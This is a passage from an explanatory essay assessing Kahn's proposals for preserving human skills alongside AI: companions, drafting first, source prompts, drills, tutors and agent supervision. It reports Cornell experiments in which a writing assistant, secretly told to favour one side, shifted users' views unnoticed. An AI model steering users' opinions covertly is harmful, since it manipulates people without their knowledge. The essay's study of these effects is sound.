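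If the effect is real, Kahn's concern should extend well beyond AI companions, since ordinary use of an assistant could also leave people with less social practice. But the participants began seeing more of other people within two weeks after they stopped using ChatGPT, so they evidently still knew how to talk to people.

### Young people

Teenagers are still learning how friendship works, so the danger for them is never-skilling, or not learning it in the first place. Gallup's November 2026 survey covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and that they were lonelier than those who hadn't. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains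 the link.

About 93 percent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. So most of the young people who use companions haven't replaced their human friends with a chatbot, although the survey can't show whether their friendships have become weaker.

A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, produced a result that sounds more worrying. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most companion users found it easier to confide in the software than in some of their friends or relatives. That fits Kahn's prediction that people will find chatbots easier. But the comparison is only with "some" friends or relatives, and most teenagers have a relative they would rather not confide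 in.

The blog post *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post concludes that confiding in a chatbot is bad for people, but it could equally be that unhappy people have more to confide.

Surveys taken at a single moment can't show whether teenagers who grow up with AI companions become less capable adults, and neither can the trials. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were 40 years old on average, and those in Li's trial were already at university. Kahn thinks society should limit children's use of companions without waiting for proof.

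### Comfort and practice

Kahn accepts part of the case for AI companions. He writes in his introduction that a constant companion might ease loneliness and help people who struggle socially to improve their skills.

There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can comfort people, at least in the short term. Sam improved students' moods, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that study, told UBC that chatbot companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends. The finding that a human stranger works better isn't much help to someone who has nobody to text.

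Chatbots can also encourage people to spend time with other people. Fang and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT's text messages and found that about 15 percent suggested a social activity and 19 percent suggested a way to develop social skills. The researchers didn't report whether anyone followed the suggestions.

Practising with a chatbot could plausibly help awkward people, but none of these trials tested this. A shy person could rehearse asking for a pay rise, starting with a partner who can't be offended, which would be easier. But a real manager has a budget and may say no, and a chatbot that rarely challenges anyone is poor preparation for that. The rehearsal would be more useful if the user told the chatbot to play a difficult manager. To find out whether it worked, researchers would have to see how the person got on with a real manager.

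## Would Kahn's proposals protect human skills?

Kahn mainly advises people who write with AI to write the first draft themselves. On Pioneers of AI, he objected to the common suggestion that people treat a chatbot only as an intern, who drafts while they edit. He prefers that the person write the draft and the chatbot criticise it, as a senior colleague might. The person still does the thinking that drafting requires, and the chatbot can point out what they missed.

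### Drafting first

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers varied when participants could use a chatbot.

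Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how far to trust them. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| When people had the chatbot | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Last third of the time | 5.77 | 1.86 |
| Never | 5.76 | 2.75 |
| Throughout | 4.71 | 3.49 |
| First third of the time | 4.51 | 3.80 |

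With 30 minutes, people who started on their own scored about a point higher, but none of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. That is awkward for Kahn, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are short of time.

The clearest benefit of drafting first was more balanced arguments. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the deal, and they then added an average of about two points in its favour that the chatbot had also raised, which is the kind of criticism Kahn has in mind. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less, correctly summarising about two of the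 seven documents, compared with three for people who never had it.

Zhi and colleagues ran a single session and didn't test anyone's reasoning later. So their experiment is some evidence that drafting first helps people think well about the task at hand, but it can't show that the habit preserves a skill.

Research on simpler decisions gives mixed support. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation reduces automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations does. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three designs meant to force people to think failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

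Suppose a sales manager has to explain in her weekly report why orders fell by 8 percent. If a chatbot writes the first draft, she gives it the figures and a few notes, one of which mentions Monday's price rise. It returns a clear page giving the price rise as the cause, and she corrects a product name and sends it. She has chosen the notes and checked some facts, but she never had to work out why orders fell, as she would have if she had written the first draft herself.

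If she writes the draft, she may start with the same explanation. But when she looks for an example to support it, she finds that orders also fell for products whose prices hadn't changed. She investigates further and learns that two large customers have postponed their orders. She rewrites the paragraph and asks the chatbot what is missing, and it asks whether those customers are likely to come back. She decides to phone and find out. She has worked out an explanation, tested it and judged the chatbot's criticism, but the report has taken her most of an hour instead of ten minutes.

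### Prompts about sources and other views

Kahn also wants chatbots to prompt people to think about where an answer came from. Links alone don't seem to do this. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but the students rarely opened the sources. The click rate was highest on ChatGPT, at about 12 percent.

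Sources can even make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

In a study of 5,151 people, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that showed sources or the AI's confidence. The labels had a small effect on trust, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In a separate interview, one user said she would assume a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

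A prompt might work better if it made checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. By that logic, a chatbot should show the relevant sentence beside its claim, not just link to a 40-page report.

Kahn's other idea is for chatbots to raise opposing views, and he suggests that regulators could require it. He offers this in his book excerpt, *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think*, as a way to break down filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their existing beliefs. The excerpt also cites a Cornell study of a separate problem, hidden bias in the AI itself. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media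 is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

Afterwards, 45 percent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without help. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them. The researchers made the bias strong and asked for people's opinions soon after they wrote, so the study doesn't show how much an ordinary chatbot changes people's views or for how long.

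In later experiments with 2,582 people, the same team found a similar shift on issues such as the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that views moved almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

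This counts against disclaimers, but Kahn's remedy for hidden bias is to require companies by law to reveal more about how they train their models and to allow independent audits. That makes sense for a bias that most users can't see.

The more balanced essays in Zhi and colleagues' experiment suggest that a chatbot can help by presenting opposing views. *It makes you think* (2025) provides similar evidence. In that study, AI-generated criticisms of an AI's suggestions got people to think more critically as they drew up a shortlist, but there were only 24 participants and the evidence was qualitative.

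### Real work and regular drills

Kahn warns employers not to leave people with nothing to do but "babysit" a machine. One danger is automation bias, which experience only partly prevents. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

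Kahn's book discusses a more dramatic experiment at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For some of them, it first went to the wrong room or appeared to break down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. Every volunteer followed the robot's directions towards a back exit, though they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs. But in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The result may therefore apply more to people in a panic than to an accountant checking a spreadsheet.

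Kahn's remedy draws on his time with Jessica Marquez, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated systems. He says people can't stay alert for long if they only watch, so they need meaningful work of their own. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that NASA could make watchers more vigilant only by introducing faults at random. Kahn also writes that NASA uses simulations to teach astronauts how a system works and where it fails. This training should reduce what he calls automation surprise, in which people are slow to notice that software has failed and then panic.

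A law firm could borrow the idea by planting an occasional error in AI-written contracts to see whether reviewers catch it. This would be a better safeguard than telling them to be careful. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk AI should remain aware of automation bias. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that regulators could assess this with a checklist or by testing whether overseers detect errors. A checklist is unlikely to be enough, since warnings failed in the later Cornell experiments.

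Kahn also suggests drills to prevent deskilling. For example, salespeople would write a pitch without AI once a quarter. He cites no evidence that four pitches a year are enough, and a drill can only maintain a skill that someone already has. A new salesperson who has never written a pitch alone needs much more practice.

The danger may be smaller for experienced staff. In Pillay's *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026), the UCL cognition researcher Sam Gilbert says maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so. Even if he is right, an occasional drill takes little time and would let managers check whether unaided work was getting worse.

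### Tutors and school bans

For students, Kahn wants AI tutors that ask questions without giving the answer. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, works like this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added study modes with a similar aim. In the Turkish mathematics trial, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot but didn't raise exam scores. Someone using a study mode at home can also switch to the ordinary chatbot when they get stuck, which students in the trial couldn't do.

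A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. These findings support the design Kahn prefers, but they don't yet support his hope that AI tutors will transform education.

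Kahn calls school bans on chatbots "a big mistake" and wants schools to teach with AI under clear rules. The two largest US school districts have since announced restrictions on student use of generative AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students.

Kahn's position is more convincing for a 17-year-old who already writes well than for a child learning to write a paragraph, who is at much greater risk of never-skilling. It is also in some tension with his call for rules to keep children from overusing AI companions, since he doesn't want to wait for proof of harm before adopting them. The same caution could justify keeping AI out of younger children's classrooms until there is better evidence that AI tutors help.

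But a ban at school does little to stop students from using AI for homework. Kahn has a better answer, the flipped classroom, in which students watch lectures or read at home and do exercises and writing in class. The work they are most tempted to give to a chatbot then happens in front of a teacher. Kahn would have AI tutors help during these lessons, but a school that bans AI could flip its classrooms too.

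Kahn also likes an Alexa setting that he says makes the assistant respond only to children who say "please" and "thank you". He gives no evidence that the setting makes children more polite to people.

### Testing people and AI together

Kahn argues that developers should measure how well people perform with AI, instead of constantly testing AI against people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that supports his argument. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so testing only the model would not have shown how little it helped doctors.

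Later studies have found modest gains for doctors who use AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the gains may be larger when doctors learn about AI or use it in a workflow designed for collaboration. Testing doctors and AI together could help developers find such designs. It could also work against Kahn's goals, because a hospital may decide to do without doctors if the model alone outscores doctors who use it.

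These tests wouldn't detect lost skills either. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial would have passed easily, because the problem showed up only in the exam. To protect skills, developers would also have to test people without the AI, ideally some weeks later.

### Who would put this into practice?

Kahn admits that AI companies have "no incentive, really" to discourage people from using their products. Kirkus Reviews (2024) said the book's key weakness was the question of how to devise and implement his "Goldilocks" solutions, and doubted that governments would manage it.

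Users may not want these solutions either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that made its chatbot more demanding could lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot just gave them answers.

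Kahn suggests that subscriptions would align companies' interests with their users' better than advertising does. They would remove one reason for companies to steer users towards a particular brand of running shoes. But subscribers who rely on a chatbot every day are the least likely to cancel, so companies would still have an incentive to encourage dependence.

Proposals that don't need an AI company's cooperation are therefore the most likely to happen. An employer can run drills or ask staff to write first drafts themselves, and a school can move writing into the classroom. Both have some reason to, since they suffer if their staff or students can't work without AI. But an employer who expects a trainee to leave within two years may not want to pay for the practice.

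### When AI does a day's work

Kahn made these proposals when most people used AI through a chat window. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without constant instructions, were only beginning to appear. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

This makes drafting first much more time-consuming. The sales manager loses less than an hour by writing her own report, but a programmer who first spent three days writing a program by hand would have little use for an agent. The programmer could instead write down the plan and describe a good result before the agent starts. This would take less time and still require thinking about the design, but it would give the programmer less practice at writing and fixing code.

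Supervision becomes harder as well. Kahn saw in 2024 that an agent is pointless if it asks for approval too often but may do serious damage if it never asks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its finished work, so they need to supervise it while it runs. But watching an agent for hours is the babysitting that Kahn says people do badly. Prompts about sources are also less practical when the result depends on hundreds of steps.

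Planted errors still make sense for agents, perhaps more than for chatbots, because they test whether supervision works. Supervised classwork and tutors that ask questions should also remain useful, since exercises are meant to help students learn, even if an agent could finish them quickly.

Drills become more important but harder to arrange. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that companies expect experts to supervise these systems while "killing the path to become an expert". A quarterly exercise won't produce a programmer who can spot a flaw in three days of an agent's work. Employers who want such people in ten years will have to give some beginners real tasks to do by hand, even when an agent could do them faster.
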